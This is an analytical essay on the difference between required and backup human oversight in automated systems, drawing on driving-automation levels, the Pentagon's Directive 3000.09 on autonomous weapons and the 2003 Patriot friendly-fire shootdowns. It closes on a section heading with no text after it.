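# Backup human versus required human: AI agents in weapons, vehicles and software, and who answers when they fail

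## What separates a backup human from a required human

Many automated systems involve a person, such as the crew of a missile battery, the driver of a partly automated car, or the user of an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as editing code or buying goods with little step-by-step direction). People often use "human oversight" and "a human in the loop" to describe two different designs for these systems. A required human must act before the system can take a given step. A backup human can step in, or is asked to, while the system proceeds on its own. The choice between the two affects how much harm occurs and how much useful work gets done. It also affects who answers for a failure, though less directly than one might expect.

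### The do-nothing test

A human is required if the system halts and stays halted when they do nothing, for example because they have fainted. If the system carries on, the human is a backup at most. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built this distinction into a mathematical model of a weapon that detects and classifies targets. In their model, a human "in the loop" must authorise an attack before it goes ahead, so a passive operator stops it. With a human "on the loop", the attack goes ahead unless the operator actively aborts it. Both operators face the same decision with the same information, and the designs differ only in whether attacking or not attacking is the default.

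A weapon can have a required human at one step and only a backup human, or none, at another. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe a pilot who reads radar data, decides that a particular aircraft is a proper target and launches a homing missile at it. The missile can't be launched without the pilot's decision, so the pilot is a required human at that step. Nobody can recall a "fire and forget" missile after launch, so from then on it has neither a required human nor a backup. The Block IV version of the Tomahawk cruise missile has a communications link that lets controllers retarget it in flight, so it still has a backup human after launch. "Human in the loop" describes both weapons. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

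A driverless car can show the reverse pattern, stopping safely on its own but needing a human to start again. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for levels of driving automation, gives the example of a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

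Even for a single step, it can be hard to tell whether the human is a backup or required. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) covers the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication it cites, a human operator certifies each target, which suggests that the human is required. The robotics writer Peter W. Singer, also cited there, describes an operator who can only veto and has half a second to do so. Those accounts cannot both be right about the same step in the same mode. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot could not fire without a human command, yet an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. If so, changing a setting turns a required human into a backup, or into no human at all, without any change to the hardware.

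### Need, duty and liability

The do-nothing test shows what the machine needs from a person. It doesn't settle what the rules require of that person, or who pays or goes to prison after a failure. In an ordinary car the three answers are roughly the same, which is probably why people confuse the questions. The car needs a driver, traffic law requires the driver's attention, and the driver is the obvious first suspect after a crash. In automated systems, the three answers can differ.

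In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. The driver must watch the road constantly because the system recognises only some hazards. The car can still keep moving for a while with nobody watching. Some manufacturers make the car brake to a full stop if the driver gives no sign of supervising, but even those cars travel some distance first. The driver is therefore a backup human, though the strict duty to watch can easily make them look like a required human.

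SAE International assigns roles according to the system's design and the instructions to the user, regardless of what the user actually does. A driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and someone who improperly falls asleep in a car that relies on them to take over is still, in SAE's terms, the person ready to take over. This is a sensible way to write a definition, but it doesn't show that the person is awake. SAE also calls its levels "technical rather than legal", so a car's level does not by itself settle who is liable.

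Douer and Meyer draw related lines between role responsibility (the operator's assigned duties), causal responsibility (the operator's actual influence on the outcome) and legal liability. They point out that an operator can carry full legal responsibility while contributing very little to what happened. Their measure of the contribution is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y is the machine's classification, Z is what the whole system ends up doing, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows what the machine concluded. It equals 1 if the outcome is independent of the machine's output, and 0 if the machine's output settles it. An operator who approves every target the machine proposes, and no others, therefore scores 0, even if the weapon cannot fire without that approval.

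Douer and Meyer found that the human share is often low even where designers give the human major functions. Their model assumes a rational operator who fully knows the machine's general accuracy, so the numbers are hard to apply to a tired operator, but the qualitative finding still holds well enough. It also helps explain the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) raises the same concern from an ergonomics perspective, arguing that turning an active controller into a passive monitor is a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the result.

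### Older ways of drawing the line

The best-known scale of automation came out of work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could control remote vehicles and manipulators with varying amounts of help from a computer, and set out ten levels. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) gives them in a later wording, which runs roughly as follows:

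1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then carries out the suggestion.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if its own program so decides.
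10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

If the operator is absent, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The two levels might otherwise look almost identical on a screen, with a button beneath a proposal. Every level up to 5 has a required human. Only level 6 has a backup human, because from level 7 upwards the person learns of the action too late to prevent it, if at all. The scale does not cover the operator's duties, so an operator at level 6 might have orders to check every proposal or might be allowed to leave.

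Critics have objected to reducing all this to a single scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" and argues that designers can aim for both high automation and high human control, which a scale running from one to the other rules out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already proposed in 2000 that designers rate four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Four ratings describe the homing missile much better than a single number does. The ten levels are still in use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied them to software that helps people explore data and found only five of the ten in practice.

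Military writers mostly describe humans as in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command, a human-on-the-loop weapon as one whose operator can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon as one that acts without any human input. The Pentagon uses similar categories. Human Rights Watch also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is limited enough. That requires judging whether the override is of any real use, which the do-nothing test cannot settle. The same judgement seems relevant to required humans. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome is a required human but has hardly more time to think than the C-RAM's operator. The system recommends a response to an incoming rocket, and the operator must decide at once whether to give the command to fire.

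For cars, the three SAE levels that matter most here are 2, 3 and 4.

| Level | What the system does | What SAE expects of the person | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, with limited recognition of hazards | Watches the road and supervises throughout | The car can carry on for a time; some cars then brake to a stop |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Need not supervise, but must respond to a takeover request | The car drives on until it issues a request and for at least several seconds after; it may then stop in its lane |
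| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing | The car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state |

*Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis's slides on the work of six carmakers, sorts these levels with yes-or-no questions. If the feature needs the driver's supervision in normal operation, it is Level 2 (or Level 1, if it controls only steering or only speed). If it needs no supervision but relies on the driver to take over when something goes wrong, it is Level 3. If it needs neither supervision nor a driver to take over, and works only under limited conditions, it is Level 4.

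Level 3 is awkward because the person in the car may stop supervising it, but then has perhaps several seconds to resume driving when needed. SAE International calls this person the "fallback-ready user", someone qualified to drive who will notice and respond to a takeover request or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE distinguishes this readiness from monitoring by comparing it to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having been watching the alarm. The carmakers acknowledge in their slides that the means of getting an inattentive driver to take over "requires invention". If the driver does not take over, the car may have a last-resort function that stops it in its lane with the hazard lights on, but SAE's definition of Level 3 does not guarantee one. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, keeps SAE's definition unchanged.

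Two features at the same automation level can give different results on the do-nothing test. SAE's examples of Level 2 include a parking feature that works only while the driver, standing outside the car, holds down a button on the key fob, and the car stops when the driver lets go. That driver is a required human throughout the manoeuvre, whereas a driver supervising a Level 2 feature on a motorway is a backup.

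### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show what the choice of default is worth. Let b be the share of the system's proposed actions that are bad, a the chance that the human is paying attention, d the chance that an attentive human catches a bad action, and r the chance that an inattentive human approves whatever comes up. Assume that attentive humans let every good action through. The share of all proposed actions that are both bad and carried out is then:

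- with a required human, b[a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r]
- with a backup human, b[a(1 − d) + (1 − a)]

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 1% are bad (b = 0.01). The human is attentive half the time (a = 0.5), so five of the ten bad actions reach an attentive human, who catches 80% of them (d = 0.8) and misses one. The other five reach an inattentive human. If the system requires approval, that person approves 20% of them (r = 0.2), so one goes ahead and four are left waiting. If the system acts unless the human vetoes, all five go ahead. In total, two harmful actions go ahead with a required human and six with a backup.

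Requiring human approval delays some good actions. Of the 990 good actions, 495 reach an inattentive human, who approves 99 and leaves 396 waiting. With a backup human, no good actions wait.

In this example, switching to a required human holds up 99 good actions for each harmful action it prevents. That ratio is (1 − b)/b, and it does not depend on a, d or r. If bad actions are rare, a required human makes sense only where a bad action is far worse than a delay. Deleting a company's records probably qualifies. Missile defence is a harder case, because holding up a good action there means that an interception never happens. Scharre and Horowitz count at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval. These weapons are meant for attacks that would arrive too quickly for a person to authorise each shot.

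The designs do equal harm in two cases. At r = 1 the inattentive human approves everything, so both designs let through 6 bad actions per 1,000. At a = 1 the human is always attentive, so the default never takes effect. Douer and Meyer assume an operator who always weighs the evidence, so their formula gives the same score to a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

In real systems, these quantities tend to move together. People have little reason to keep watching a machine that seldom fails, and researchers call the resulting decline in attention automation complacency. Suppose engineers halve the error rate to b = 0.005 and attention drops from 0.5 to 0.2 as a result. Harm with a backup human then falls by only 30%, from 6 per 1,000 to 4.2. Detection also depends on the operator's circumstances. The University of York, in its guidance on human control of AI, notes that people can override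 a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so. An operator with half a second to veto an action has little time to apply knowledge or skill.

Most of the disputes in the cases ahead are about one of these quantities. For a missile crew with seconds to decide, the problem is d, however hard the crew concentrates. For a driver in a car that nearly always drives itself well, the problem is a. A programmer who faces a long run of permission prompts from a coding agent may drift towards r = 1, so approval rates are the figures to check in that case. Lawmakers have mostly worked on a, by ordering the person to pay attention. Such an order may well raise a, but whenever the person is still distracted, the outcome depends on what the machine does by default.

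## The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a policy that the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sorts weapons largely by whether a person or the machine picks the target, so it is the closest thing in weapons policy to the do-nothing test. Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve some weapons before the military develops or fields them. The directive bans no type of weapon and has no general rule that a human must approve each strike, although officials sometimes describe it as if it did.

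When the directive first came out, no other country had published such a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The department reissued it in 2017 without substantive change, and the 2023 revision was also modest. An official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged, which is mostly right, though a few of the small changes matter. The rules bind only the Department of Defense, so they don't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones. They also don't cover cyber operations, mines or unarmed vehicles.

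### Three categories

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself once someone has switched it on. Engaging a target means attacking it. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and decide when to fire, but the operator must decide which ones to attack.

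| Category | If the operator does nothing after activation | The human's role in choosing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon attacks what it selects | None |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon attacks what it selects unless the operator stops it | Backup |
| Semi-autonomous | The weapon attacks nothing until an operator has selected a target; it may then finish the attack alone | Required |

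The two main definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if its owners *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has picked. A drone that could select and engage targets alone, but whose owners mean to use it only on targets a person has chosen, fits both. The directive addresses part of this overlap by exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode intended for autonomous use. If South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot really has an automatic mode, an American version would need the review even if its crew never switched that mode on.

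The definition of operator-supervised weapons is stricter than the do-nothing test, because the operator must be able to intervene in time to make a difference. A weapon that gives the operator only half a second to veto might not qualify. But the directive sets no minimum time, and how long the operator has will probably depend on the speed of the incoming threat.

### What "appropriate" judgment requires

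The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper, which called "appropriate" a flexible term and said the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. According to the primer, human judgment over the use of force means involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. For example, a commander might study an area, conclude that only enemy radars are operating there, and launch a weapon that will attack any radar it detects. On this reading, the commander has exercised judgment over the use of force, even though nobody chose the radar that the weapon hits.

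A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. This is true only in the sense that somebody has to switch the weapon on, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without anybody approving the target.

The requirement consists mostly of engineering and training duties. The military must test weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off. One provision creates something like a required human. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator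 before continuing, so the attack ends if the operator doesn't respond. This safeguard works only when the weapon can detect that it has left its limits, which is easy for a time limit or a map boundary but much harder when the people on the ground have changed.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the rules settles what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is defensible, because a crew facing incoming rockets can't deliberate as the planners of an air raid can. But it means that almost any weapon used under a trained commander could arguably meet the standard, so the review has to provide most of the restraint.

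### The senior review, step by step

The directive includes a flow chart for working out which weapons need the review. In simplified form, officials ask:

1. Is the weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use, or is it close enough to one that has already passed the review? If so, it needs no new review.
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel (equipment rather than people) and defends a site or vehicle with people in it against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers? If so, it is exempt.
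3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only materiel and defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operations? If so, it is exempt.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against materiel? If so, it is exempt.
5. If the answer to all of these is no, the weapon needs the senior review.

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps the weapon within limits of time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets. They also need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for testing.

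The officials review the weapon again before the military fields it, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the research chief. Plans were enough at the first stage, but now the officials must verify test results from realistic conditions, adequate training, a way of monitoring the weapon in service and a full legal review. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If the military later makes substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, the weapon must go through both stages again.

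The 2023 revision added the flow chart and an advisory working group of officials. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these additions made a vague process clear enough to follow but imposed no major new limits.

The exemption for defensive weapons covers machines that the military has used for decades. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 version of the directive, cited Aegis destroyers, the ship-based Phalanx gun and its ground-based version, the C-RAM, as examples of long-standing autonomy. The main argument for the exemption is that incoming rockets leave little time to approve each shot.

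The exemption has grown, though. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered only the defence of crewed sites and the onboard defence of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft. The 2023 version adds networked defence by weapons located elsewhere, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The argument from urgency is weaker for uncrewed craft because they have no crew to save. The 2012 version also barred exempt defensive weapons from selecting humans as targets, and the 2023 version limits them to materiel. Neither wording clearly excludes crewed aircraft, which Patriot missile crews misidentified in 2003.

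In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review at the request of any official who conducts it. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver to cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the military departments to carry out legal reviews of the weapons they acquire. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

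It is unclear whether any weapon has completed the review. As of March 2019 none had been required to undergo it, according to a Pentagon spokesperson. Before the 2023 revision, Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 paper with Scharre and later ran the Pentagon office that handles review requests, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the full process. Since then officials have declined to discuss particular weapons, though one told DefenseScoop in August 2023 that the process had started. A law now requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so committee members may know more than the public does.

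### What turns on the semi-autonomous label

If a military service can class its weapon as semi-autonomous, it skips both rounds of senior review, so it needs no waiver and no sign-off from the three senior officials. The weapon still goes through testing and legal review, and the rules on controls and training still apply. The service can ask the working group whether its weapon needs the senior review, but the directive doesn't require it to. Pentagon purchasing guidance is supposed to make officials document why a weapon is exempt, but that doesn't provide an independent check.

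The "semi-autonomous" label also covers more weapons than the phrase "selected by an operator" suggests. It includes fire-and-forget homing missiles, even though some of them lock on to a target only after launch. They qualify because crews follow procedures meant to "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, has only the chosen targets in view. The missile itself may be unable to tell the chosen ship from one nearby, so whether it hits the right one depends on how well the crew aimed and timed the shot.

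The 2012 version also required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage anything an authorised operator had not already selected. This was in effect a do-nothing rule, because the weapon could not attack new targets without hearing from the operator. The 2023 version omits this requirement. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit, since it covers only weapons intended to attack targets an operator has selected. But an intention is weaker protection than a design requirement, particularly for drones whose radio links an enemy will try to jam.

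### Harpy, Altius and the formation that scatters

The Harpy, an Israeli drone, has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an essay from July 2026, calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its classification depends largely on how operators use it. If they send it after one radar they have already located, it works much like a homing missile. If they send it to attack any radar it detects in an area, they have chosen only the area and the type of target. The 2023 directive states that a general class or type of target is not a "specific target group", so the Harpy is autonomous in that second use. The US military would need the senior review to field it that way, because none of the exemptions covers an offensive weapon that destroys its targets.

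The abilities of the Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril, suggest a backup human, but their reported use suggests a required one. According to a Just Security essay, the drones can carry out an entire mission by themselves and work in groups under one person through Anduril's Lattice software. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make the human a backup. But the essay also reports a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision to attack or abort, and a drone used that way has a required human.

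The word "intended" allows the Pentagon to class such a drone by its use, provided that it has no mode meant for autonomous attack. The drone gets the same label whether its software refuses to fire without approval or its unit merely has orders to wait for approval. The difference could matter greatly in combat, because a commander under pressure can change an order faster than engineers can change a weapon. However, the directive forbids combatant commanders, who run US operations in the field, to use or modify a weapon outside its exempt category without senior approval.

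Outsiders can rarely check which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 UN report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have been used in Libya without a data link to its operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

The hardest of these cases involves the phrase "specific target group", which the 2012 version used but did not define. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

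One answer is that the operator selected those tanks, and they remain selected wherever they go. The drones then have to tell them apart from other tanks. Suppose ten tanks scatter into an area that holds ten more of the same model, and the drones recognise the model but not the individual vehicle. On average, half of their hits will be on tanks that no operator selected. Those tanks might still be lawful targets, but the machine will have chosen them. The other answer is that the operator selected a formation, which no longer exists, so the drones must turn back or ask again. The directive's limits on time and area help a little, since the commander can order the swarm not to hunt beyond a certain valley or after a certain hour, but they don't settle what it may do within those limits. A rule that the weapon must ask for a new decision once a group has broken up would settle this, but the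 drones would lose targets whenever the radio link was down. According to the essay, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm broke the law of war in the meantime.

### The munition or the software

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon's definition is written in terms of function but that people still read it as being about drones and missiles. Increasingly, software combines the sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides what should strike them and when. Ukraine runs around 400 types of drone through shared battlefield software called Delta. In this view, a definition that covers only the munition leaves out the software where the lethal decision happens.

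The 2023 text gives the criticism some support because it added an exclusion for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that produces a list of targets but launches nothing could well be excluded. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

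This would cover software that orders strikes by itself, but not software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, since the officer's approval is a further human intervention. An officer who approves everything on the list scores zero on Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility, yet the Pentagon counts the weapons as semi-autonomous and requires no senior review. The House defence bill comes closer to addressing this problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force, including target development.

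The Just Security essay argues instead that the definitions should be tightened, not replaced. It asks the Pentagon to explain how they apply to current weapons, define the limits of "specific target group", and decide how to classify AI agents that propose courses of action. But it partly agrees with the other side, accepting that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected systems rather than in any one weapon. Tightening seems the better first step for scattered formations and drones like the Altius, where the categories are sound but their boundaries are unclear. It would do little about target lists, where the problem is how much attention the approving officer gives them, which no definition of a weapon covers.

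### Who must take care

The directive puts responsibility on the people who authorise, direct or carry out the use of a weapon. They must all act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The duty is the same for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a commander still has it when the machine chooses the target.

The duty of appropriate care governs conduct, though, and the directive attaches no penalty to it. The directive also has no rule for dividing blame between the general who approved a mission and the sergeant at the console. An operator with half a second to veto a shot owes appropriate care just as a planner with a week does, so the operator could still become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent. The clause doesn't mention manufacturers. The military departments must design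 and test weapons properly and certify that operators are trained, and a failure in any of these duties could cause a bad strike. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command.

### NSPM-11 and the update

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days (until 3 September) to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum gives little guidance on content. The update should keep up with AI, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit a wider policy of speeding up military use of AI. The memorandum does not order the Secretary to require human approval of strikes or to weaken the senior review.

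Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. One paragraph of the memorandum makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but the obligations it lists concern only censorship, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy, and it adds nothing about who answers for a strike on the wrong target.

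Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter on 12 June how the department would limit the risks of any revision that rushed weapons into service, cut testing short or curtailed human judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS that the update itself was less of a concern, because the military wants weapons that work reliably, but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

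The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a bill that would do some of this. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would write the senior review into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, with records of how it selected its targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Even the Senate's terms mostly describe a backup human, since they ensure that someone can step in but do not require anyone's approval. Whether to require approval is also at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic and in the UN negotiations of the same year.

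Searches of news reports and the web in early December 2026 found no updated directive, three months after the deadline. The department may have issued one without publicity. By law it must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but it could do so privately. Meanwhile, CSIS puts the 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group at roughly $54 billion, compared with $225 million when the group began in late 2025. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials were working to set up a whole command for autonomous weapons. Hegseth had proposed the command two months before the memo.

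## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. Accounts differ on how automatic the firing was. The best evidence suggests that in both cases the missiles would not have launched unless the people in charge had acted. But the crew in the first shootdown had little to go on except the computer's classification of the aircraft, and the person who triggered the second launch probably didn't mean to fire.

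### Semi-automatic and automatic

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes in which a crew can run the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies targets, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Pentagon now exempts this sort of operator-supervised defence from senior review. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

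Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely, so the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to take part in each step. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on this mode, but his warning had no effect.

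### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry's findings, describes what happened next. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their self-defence rules allowed.

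The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working largely alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", and a reader could easily take either phrase to mean that it fired automatically.

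The board's summary states that the crew launched the missile, and *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) specifies that the system was in a semi-autonomous mode that required human approval for each shot. However, according to Hawley, commanders changed the procedures after the Tornado shootdown so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that some automatic setting was already on. Perhaps that setting covered ballistic missiles but not anti-radiation missiles. Either way, the evidence favours a required human who approved the shot.

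Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached might not have survived.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which in effect turned the backup human into a required one. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

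On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, which found White's jet.

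US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different version. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that two batteries and the command centre had mistaken the jet for a missile. The three reports reinforced one another, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The two versions may be closer than they look. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together and following the same aircraft could generate false tracks resembling ballistic missiles. If that happened here, White's jet produced the ghost missile, and the second battery's sighting did not independently confirm the first. Hawley calls the instruction to go to ready "tantamount to an order to engage", so an investigator could have recorded it as an order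 to launch. Hawley's version seems more likely, since it accounts for the standby procedure and Central Command's summary apparently doesn't.

Neither Hawley nor The Washington Post gives the number of seconds the director had. Hawley notes only that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to seek permission from the Air Force.

### What the inquiries found

The British board listed several contributory factors and blamed no single one. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

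Both methods of electronically identifying the Tornado failed. Its encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, perhaps because its communications were poor. The board thought a fuller picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

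The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a short summary of a classified report on the Patriot's performance. The panel found that the encrypted identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between the Patriot and other air-defence systems were weak. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

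Those figures show why trusting the display was so dangerous. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one per 20,500, which could easily look near-perfect to a battery's crew. But US crews made only 11 engagements, so the two mistakes were 18% of them. When real targets are rare enough, a system can be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong nearly a fifth of the time when it fires.

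The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only supposed anti-radiation missile that US crews fired at was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but it supports the British board's complaint about the criteria.

The automation was also useful. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the incoming missiles killed anyone in the coalition or did any damage. Requiring slow, careful approval of every shot could have prevented some of those interceptions.

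### Why supervisors lose the skill to intervene

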